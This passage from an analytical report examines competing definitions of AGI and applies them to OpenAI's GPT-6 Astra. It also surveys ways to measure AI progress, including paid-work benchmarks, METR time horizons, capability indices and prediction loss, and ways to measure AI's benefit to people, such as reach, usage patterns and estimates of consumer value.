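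The equal weights are hard to defend except as a convention. A point for hearing counts as much as a point for mathematics, though an employer or a safety officer would seldom value them equally. A theory of human abilities also may not suit machines. In people the ten abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a person's total gives some indication of each. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so its total of 57% doesn't indicate its level in either.

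The paper's definition of AGI excludes economic criteria by design. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. An AI could match an educated adult's cognitive abilities and still cost too much to employ, or could displace millions of workers while lacking one of those abilities.

### OpenAI's five levels and its leaders' announcements

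OpenAI made its own scale in 2024. In July, Bloomberg reported that executives had shown staff five levels: chatbots that converse, "reasoners" that solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that take actions for a user, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. The executives said OpenAI was on the first level and close to the second.

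OpenAI's scale describes kinds of use but sets no thresholds for reaching each level. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, operates browsers, spreadsheets and design software by itself, which puts it on the third level. It also helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so it arguably belongs on the fourth. Whether it does depends on how much invention that level requires, which the scale doesn't specify.

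Altman has become less willing to define AGI and more willing to suggest that it is here. In August 2025 he called it "not a super useful term". That October he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a different goal, a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes them as saying they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The new goal has a date, which AGI never had. However, The Decoder objected that it let Altman choose his own performance target and left open whether such a researcher would count as AGI.

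In 2026 Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". Both remarks appear in TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July he went further and said that the "singularity" had arrived, a term that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explains as the point where AI surpasses humans. That claim is hard to reconcile with the view of OpenAI's president, who in September still thought readers could make up their own minds about AGI.

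When Greg Brockman launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, he left it "up to the reader" whether the model qualified as AGI, and added, "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

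"Mission concept" is an accurate term, since AGI appears in both certificates of incorporation, but that makes the informality harder to excuse. If AGI has arrived, the job of the Foundation's directors has changed from preparing for it to being responsible for whether it benefits everyone, and one would expect them to have said so.

### One model under four tests

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because OpenAI published many results for it and the company's president thinks it qualifies as AGI. OpenAI has since released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the results below are for GPT-6 Astra, the September model.

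Under OpenAI's Charter, a system counts as AGI if it outperforms people at most paid work. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. That is fast progress, but Astra still left more than a quarter of the tasks undone, and its score can't establish that it outperforms people without a human score on the same tasks.

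GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI published in September 2025, comes much closer to the Charter's wording. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the launch materials did not include a GDPval result. TechTrenches made the same point and added the fair qualifications that GDPval tests one-off tasks, which are much easier than holding a job for months, and that leaving it out does not prove that Astra did badly. OpenAI may have had a mundane reason for the omission, but it announced the "AGI era" without reporting a result from a test relevant to its own definition of AGI.

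Whether AGI has arrived under the 2023 profit threshold depends on how one reads "ability". OpenAI was losing money in January 2025 and cannot plausibly have earned $100 billion in profit since. If forecasts count, the case that it has met the threshold is stronger, because investors who value the company at $1.25 trillion presumably expect it to make far more than $100 billion eventually. However, those investors are also paying for models that OpenAI has not built yet.

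Astra does better by the standard in *Levels of AGI*. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that test how well a system learns as it goes, where the average human tester scored 48%. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is beyond almost everyone. Given these scores and its science results, it seems fair to call Astra at least Competent, the level that the paper linked to older ideas of AGI. The weakness in this rating is that *Levels of AGI* compares a system with adults who have the skill in question, and nobody has made that comparison for most kinds of mental work.

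The ARC-AGI-3 result should also be read with caution. MindStudio, which sells AI tools and so is not an ideal source, reports that OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, and that the older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. Such additions can raise scores a great deal. TechRepublic reports that NVIDIA scored 100% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by adding memory and other tools, while the model alone scored about 30%. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called Astra's result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

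The adapter hardly matters under the Charter, because its definition refers to "systems" and an employer does not care which part of a system does the work. *A Definition of AGI* makes the adapter much more important, because memory added from outside is the kind of contortion the paper warns about. Astra would probably score well above GPT-5's 57%, particularly in reasoning. But if it had full marks in nine abilities and, like GPT-5, none in long-term memory storage, it would score 90% and would not be an AGI under the paper's definition. The launch results give no good reason to think that the model itself keeps what it learns from one job to the next.

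| Test | What a yes requires | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most paid work | Not shown |
| Microsoft contract of 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | No on earnings, arguable on forecasts |
| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level | Matching the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks | Probably yes |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in all ten abilities | Probably no |

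Better data would settle some of this. A GDPval score with a human comparison would help in applying the Charter's definition, and a full run of the ten-ability tests would replace a guess with a measured score. But even with perfect data, the last two tests could disagree, because *Levels of AGI* lets strength in most areas make up for weakness in a few, whereas *A Definition of AGI* fails a system for a single serious gap. The first approach is probably more useful to someone who wants to know whether office workers are about to lose their jobs, while the second suits someone who wants to know whether a machine has every human mental ability.

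### Whether to keep the term

Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and the Astra results support that description. Altman has said that it is "not a single point, but a transition", in which AI overtakes people on one dimension after another. If so, AGI will have no exact arrival date. Siegler, a technology investor and writer, thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that there may never be a single moment when everything changed. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told VentureBeat in 2023 that arguing over who gets to declare AGI lends weight to the claim that it is possible and distracts from the question of whether OpenAI's mission is legitimate.

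OpenAI has started to propose measures that don't use the term "AGI". In November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested that AI labs agree on a series of limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and that a lab should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A series of thresholds suits a gradual transition better than a single threshold. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be and, like the Charter, it names no judge, so it is unclear who would check that labs keep to the limits. Perplexity is also a poor measure of paid work or of who benefits from it.

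The case for a fixed test rests on the promises OpenAI has attached to AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, the Charter's promise to stop competing takes effect when a responsible project comes close to building AGI first. Without a test for AGI, nobody can say when another project has come close, so OpenAI could keep the promise on its website indefinitely without having to act on it. TechTrenches similarly argues that people could dispute the Charter's definition of AGI but could still check it, because it "pointed at payroll", whereas nobody can check a personal judgment made at a product launch.

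A fixed test for AGI only has to be good enough for the decisions that depend on it, even though it will measure intelligence imperfectly and labs will train their models to pass it. A voting age of 18 works in the same way, although people mature gradually. Several decisions depend on whether AGI has arrived, so OpenAI might need more than one test. It could use a measure of paid work for questions about jobs and income, and a lower threshold for cooperation with rivals.

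The end of the Microsoft clause has made this easier. Before April 2026, any definition the Foundation adopted could have moved billions of dollars between OpenAI and Microsoft, so Microsoft would have had good reason to contest the wording. OpenAI still has reasons to bias its answer, because declaring AGI helps sell a product or a share offering, and admitting that a rival is close could oblige it to stop competing. These incentives are reasons to choose outside judges and publish the criteria before the next launch, and the Foundation could probably now do both without asking Microsoft.

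## Measuring progress toward a technology not yet built

Whether or not AGI has arrived, the directors of a company like OpenAI need to know how fast AI is improving, because that determines how long they have to prepare. In 2016 OpenAI planned to track progress with a single score. Little came of the plan, and researchers now use several partial indicators, which sometimes give conflicting results for the same model.

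### The living metric of 2016

In June 2016, OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals. The first was to build a "living metric" of its progress, which would measure how well an AI agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game. The other three goals were projects that OpenAI expected to raise the score: an off-the-shelf robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language, and a single agent that could play any game in the metric.

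OpenAI planned to build the metric from Gym, its collection of test environments for AI agents, and to include games, robotics and language tasks. Every environment would use the same format for information and actions, so that one agent could attempt them all. A lab with separate programs that excelled at chess and translation would therefore get little credit for generality. The metric was "living" because OpenAI meant to keep changing its contents.

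The wording is very close to a definition that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed nine years earlier. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

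Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three environments existed:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | General learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The general learner scores 0.8/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.119, which is about 120 times higher even though it is very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess.

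Nobody can use the formula directly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that this was not straightforward. The weights are also open to objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are plainly wrong for an organisation that wants to benefit humanity. A hospital ward is an extremely complex environment, so the formula would give it almost no weight, and an agent could get a high score mostly from simple tasks such as pressing buttons.

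OpenAI planned to avoid computing K by using a finite list of tasks, but the score would then depend on who chose the tasks.

### What became of the 2016 goals

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Universe* introduced a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". An agent in Universe saw a computer screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The platform had about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games, but only 100 of those games had a score that an agent could learn from.

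OpenAI wanted to find out whether agents could carry skills from one task to another, something agents were very bad at. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo told Scientific American (2016) that with a system trained on one maze, "if you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost." In OpenAI's modest first result, an agent trained for an hour scored +17 at the tennis game Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored −11 because the game ran too fast for them.

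OpenAI promised a benchmark for skill transfer "in upcoming weeks". It later retired Universe in favour of a library of old console games, and it seems never to have published an agent's score on the living metric. Others had similar trouble. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) catalogued tests of AI for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Its test of generality was whether a single system could solve every problem in the catalogue that some system had already solved. The catalogue listed this as unsolved, and the project stopped after 2017.

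The language project succeeded. In 2016 OpenAI thought there was no promising way to get a machine to carry on a conversation, but six years later ChatGPT could. It grew out of models that learned by predicting text, whereas the living metric was designed for agents that learned by collecting rewards.

The games project is harder to judge. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy director, told Congress that OpenAI had systems able to beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2. That was impressive, but those systems specialized in Dota, and the 2016 goal was a single agent that plays everything. A closer modern test is ARC-AGI-3, whose 135 puzzle environments come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter described earlier and 62.7% with the standard set-up, according to EconoTimes. That is much closer to the 2016 goal than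 the Dota systems were.

The least progress has been on the household robot. An OpenAI robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, but the company had disbanded its robotics team by 2021 and later rebuilt it. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, much as a household robot would have to work in an unfamiliar home. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a separate test with physical robot arms, scoring 79, though laboratory robot arms are still far from a machine that can do housework.

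### Tests of paid work

Given the Charter's definition of AGI, a test of paid work is the most relevant kind of indicator for OpenAI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes the one OpenAI built. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each, it picked the occupations with the highest total pay whose tasks are mostly digital. Total pay across the resulting 44 occupations is about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes a professional seven hours on average.

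To grade a model, OpenAI shows a task and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human expert, to another professional in the same occupation. The grader ranks the pieces, which takes over an hour per comparison. In the first results, on 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. In a later update, the best model reached roughly 74%.

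Two graders looking at the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The grading was also not fully blind, since Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name. The tasks are one-off and come with full instructions, whereas people in real jobs have to find out what needs doing, often by asking colleagues. The test also leaves out manual work. A score of 74% therefore does not mean that AI could take over 74% of jobs, or even all of the work in one of the 44 occupations.

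OpenAI did not report a GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis ran its own adapted version. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons under the usual Elo formula. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each task. Astra also improved by 6 points on the firm's general index, so a board that looked only at that index would have seen the release as an improvement.

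*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that choosing tasks by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's revenue will come mostly from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves. Its test covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% when the test launched in November 2026. This approach makes sense for an investor but suits OpenAI's mission less well, since "most economically valuable work" includes a great deal of work that will never be a lucrative market for AI.

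### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few of the day-long ones has a horizon of two hours.

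METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that, in METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but conceded in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that this already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about 12. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

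Small differences in the doubling time matter a lot for planning. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there about 20 months after Astra's release, in the spring of 2028. At the old rate of seven months, they would get there around the start of 2030.

The individual time horizons are rough estimates. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that, for the January 2026 update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The trend appears more reliable than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by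 less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in task length can mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These two tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart.

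Most of METR's tasks are in software, where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added work that requires judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while it had rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below" it. A week-long horizon in programming gives a board good evidence of a model's programming ability, but it is rather weak evidence that the model could do work such as running a hospital.

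### Combined scales

One response to narrow tests is to combine many of them. The research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were not all run on the same tests. In November 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The record rose 5 points in about two months, compared with the 2 to 3 points expected from its earlier pace of about 14 points a year.

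That shows AI is speeding up only if a point on the index always represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property, unlike a thermometer, on which one degree is always the same difference in temperature. In his view, benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. If he is right, the index can rank models but can't reliably show whether progress is accelerating.

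An index also hides differences between abilities. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch first gave the model an overall score of 166. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's overall score later rose to 169 without a new version of the model, presumably because Epoch had added results.

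A high index score does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Prediction error

Developers have their own indicator, called loss, which requires no exam. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, and loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. If that probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2 and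 loss to about 0.69. The idea predates AI as a field. Eckersley and Nasser's catalogue cites a 1951 experiment in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predict English text.

OpenAI published its record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026, using its own code as the text to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

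Loss is a useful indicator because it changes smoothly, is easy to measure and doesn't depend on graders' tastes. But outsiders cannot repeat a measurement made on OpenAI's private code. If that code includes recent work by OpenAI's own models, later models might also predict it better for that reason alone. The figures are strong evidence that something in training has improved a great deal, but nobody has a reliable way to tell from a fall in loss what new things a model can do, so they are weak evidence about what users will get from it.

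### AI that does AI research

If AI takes over AI research, progress could speed up further, so labs also track how much of that research AI already does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate has a weakness in that it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

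The share of work AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speed-up could be larger if Claude also helped with the work people led. Newsroom America reported that METR's outside assessment of Anthropic suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.

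Readers cannot check that figure properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is understandable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. In 2018, Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, complained to Congress that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, and suggested that a government agency measure AI.

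OpenAI has set dated milestones for the same kind of progress. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI does not seem to have stated formally whether it met the September target. GPT-6 Astra, which it released that month, can finish a week's programming by itself, which makes it at least as useful as many interns at well-defined work. The evidence is weaker for less tidy work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. On a generous reading OpenAI probably met the target, but it had published no test for deciding whether it had.

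The 2028 target may be getting easier. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* describes a June 2026 note in which OpenAI expected AI systems to conduct a significant portion of its research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers. Anthropic could claim to have met that standard already with its 26%. If OpenAI wants the target to be a useful measure of progress, it should publish the tasks an automated researcher must complete, and the name of whoever will judge the results, well before the deadline.

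### Saturation and reliability

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launching it. By comparison, error rates on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, took six years to fall from 28% to 3%, according to OpenAI's Universe announcement.

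After saturation, a model twice as good at mathematics could gain at most 2.4 points, so progress would appear to stop. METR also had too few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6, which contributed to the wide interval around the model's time horizon. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars. GDPval can avoid a ceiling by comparing models' work with a strong model's instead of a human expert's, but it would then no longer measure AI against people.

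Benchmarks can also make models look more dependable than they are. A score of 90% could come from a model that always answers the same 90% of questions correctly, or from one that has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first model, but the second could get any question wrong.

Small error rates add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has only about a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, if its errors are independent and it doesn't catch them. METR's headline time horizon is based on a 50% chance of success, which is less useful for tasks that can't be retried, such as surgery, than for a program that a researcher can run again. For many uses, METR's 80% horizon is more relevant, and it is always shorter.

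### Capability and benefit

All of these indicators measure what AI can do, and any of them could rise while people become better or worse off. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed a 100% score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, alongside the model's results in mathematics. The skills behind that score help companies find holes in their software before criminals do, but they also help the criminals. Which effect is larger depends on who has the model and how quickly companies can fix their software.

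The living metric would have had the same limitation. It was meant to score agents on how well they achieved their users' goals, so an agent that wrote persuasive letters for a fraudster would have scored well. Tests of paid work come closer to measuring benefit, because someone is willing to pay for the result. But a model that drafts a contract as well as a lawyer would get the same GDPval score whether the client paid less, the law firm kept the saving, or a junior lawyer lost her job.

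Capability still matters to the mission, since a model can't discover medicines without being capable in chemistry. However, OpenAI's directors could reasonably see some increases in capability as bad news. If the share of research done by AI rose from 26% to 80% in a year, cures might arrive sooner, but safety staff would have less time to check each new model before the next one replaced it.

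## Measuring benefit to humanity

AI companies constantly test what their models can do, but they test much less often whether people end up better off. Charities have worked on measuring such benefits for decades because they can't judge their success by profit, though their methods suit a vaccination campaign better than a mission as broad as OpenAI's.

### From spending to impact

Evaluators describe a charity's work as a chain from money and activities to outputs, outcomes and impact. Suppose a charity spends $100,000 on tutoring 500 pupils, and 300 of them pass an exam. Its output is 500 pupils tutored, at $200 each, and its outcome is 300 passes. If 250 of the 300 would have passed anyway, its impact is 50 passes, at $2,000 each. If the charity divided its spending by all 300 passes, it would report $333 per pass and look six times as effective as it was.

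The counterfactual is what would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe it, because the same pupil can't both have a tutor and not have one. Evaluators instead estimate it from similar pupils who had no tutor. Pupils who sign up for tutoring are often keener than those who don't, which makes a simple comparison misleading. A randomized trial avoids this by assigning tutoring by lot. With enough pupils, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the tutoring.

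Attribution, meaning how to divide credit among several contributors, is harder. Suppose a new medicine saves 1,000 lives, and developing it required both a team of chemists and an AI model. Removing either one would have meant no medicine, so each has an impact of 1,000 lives, for a total of 2,000, twice the number saved. If instead either of two AI models would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so each has an impact of zero, although together they saved 1,000 people.

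For many everyday uses, OpenAI's models are interchangeable with its rivals' models, so its board would need to estimate separately what AI does for people and what difference OpenAI's existence makes. The second estimate would have to include OpenAI's effects on its rivals, such as pushing them to cut prices or release models sooner.

### What an organisation should answer for

Measuring impact is expensive, and some organisations have no sensible way to do it. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who objected to the loss of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement, has studied this problem with V. Kasturi Rangan of Harvard Business School. Their paper *What Impact?* (2014) argued that not every organisation with a social mission should measure long-term impact, by which they meant lasting changes in people's lives and in society.

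In Ebrahim and Rangan's framework, what an organisation should measure depends on how well people understand the link between its work and the result, and on how much of the necessary work it does itself. A relief agency that hands out food after an earthquake knows that food prevents hunger but has little control over the survivors' later lives, so it should measure how many meals it delivers and how quickly. A group that campaigns for a new law can seldom prove that it caused the law to pass, so it should look for signs of influence. An organisation that understands the causes and runs most of the steps itself can reasonably be held responsible for outcomes. Ebrahim and Rangan thought funders were better placed than the organisations they fund to measure effects on a whole society, because funders can look across many projects.

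OpenAI Group controls the early links in its chain almost completely, because it decides what to train, what to release and what to charge. Its control weakens once a user receives an answer, and nobody understands well how a billion people's use of chatbots changes an economy. Under this framework, OpenAI Group should answer for its outputs and for the outcomes nearest to its products, such as whether pupils learn or vulnerable users come to harm. The Foundation, as a funder with a stake in the whole enterprise, is the natural body to study the wider effects.

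The mission sentence promises much more than that, because OpenAI undertakes to "ensure" the last link in the chain. Only some of the links leading up to it are measurable today:

| Link | Possible measure | Who can measure it now |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Number of users and where they live | The company |
| Use | Share of conversations about work, health or study | The company, from samples |
| Outcome | Users' exam results, income or health | Researchers who follow users |
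| Impact | Difference from similar people without the tool | Researchers running trials, one use at a time |
| AGI benefits all of humanity | Gains minus losses across everyone | Nobody |

OpenAI has an advantage over most charities because it can change its product for a random half of its users and compare the results. Internet companies often do this to find out which design gets more clicks. OpenAI could use the same method to find out which version of ChatGPT leaves people better informed or less lonely.

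### How many people the labs reach

OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (August 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 1 billion, "across geographies, income levels, and demographic groups", or about one person in eight. This figure measures reach, so it counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as someone who runs a business with ChatGPT's help. It is also far short of "all of humanity". The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people were offline, and even a free chatbot can't reach them directly.

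*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, provides the best public evidence on who those users are. They used software to classify a large sample of messages from personal accounts, so that no person had to read them. Among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by the middle of 2025. Use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

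Growth rates exaggerate progress in places that start from almost nothing. If AI use rises from 1% to 4% of adults in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one, the poor country has quadrupled its use, but the gap between them has widened from 19 percentage points to 26.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, includes a measure that avoids this problem. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. In the September 2025 report, *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption*, Singapore scored about 4.6 and India about 0.27, a seventeenfold difference. Anthropic also found that countries with 1% higher income per person tended to have about 0.7% higher use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 60%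 more per person.

These figures are more informative about "all of humanity" than a headcount because they show who is missing. They cover only one company, though, and Claude is especially popular with programmers, so they may exaggerate how unequal AI use is in general. OpenAI could publish the same ratio for ChatGPT every year with little effort.

### What users do and what they gain

About 73% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues studied from mid-2025 were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About a tenth of all messages were for tutoring or teaching. This use may bring a lot of benefit that national income statistics will mostly miss, because they don't count a free answer to a parent's question about a child's homework. But the data measure only use, so they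 don't show whether a conversation about homework helped a child understand fractions or just gave the child an answer to copy.

One way to value a free service is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI and found that American users would want about $98 on average to go without it for a month. They estimated the total benefit to Americans in 2024 at about $97 billion. Because their method compares life with and without generative AI, it comes closer to measuring impact than any count of users. However, it values the industry as a whole. The figure for ChatGPT alone would be much smaller, since most people could switch to a rival.

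The method also counts only the user. A student who cheats with a chatbot may value it highly, and so may a company that has stopped hiring illustrators. Richer people can afford to demand more money before giving something up, so a total in dollars gives their benefits more weight.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much time Claude saves at work. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), it had Claude estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken a person without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that its help had cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted such tools over ten years, annual US labour productivity growth would increase by about 1.8 percentage points.

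In this study, Claude, the product under evaluation, guessed how long each task would have taken without it. The estimate also omits time that people spend outside the conversation checking or correcting Claude's work. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and another 20 minutes of checking, the saving falls from 80% to 58%. The Economic Index also records whether people delegate whole tasks to Claude or work through them with it. The share of conversations in which people delegated the whole task rose from 27% to 39% over about eight months in 2025. This rise is a useful early warning of a change in how people work, but it doesn't show who benefited.

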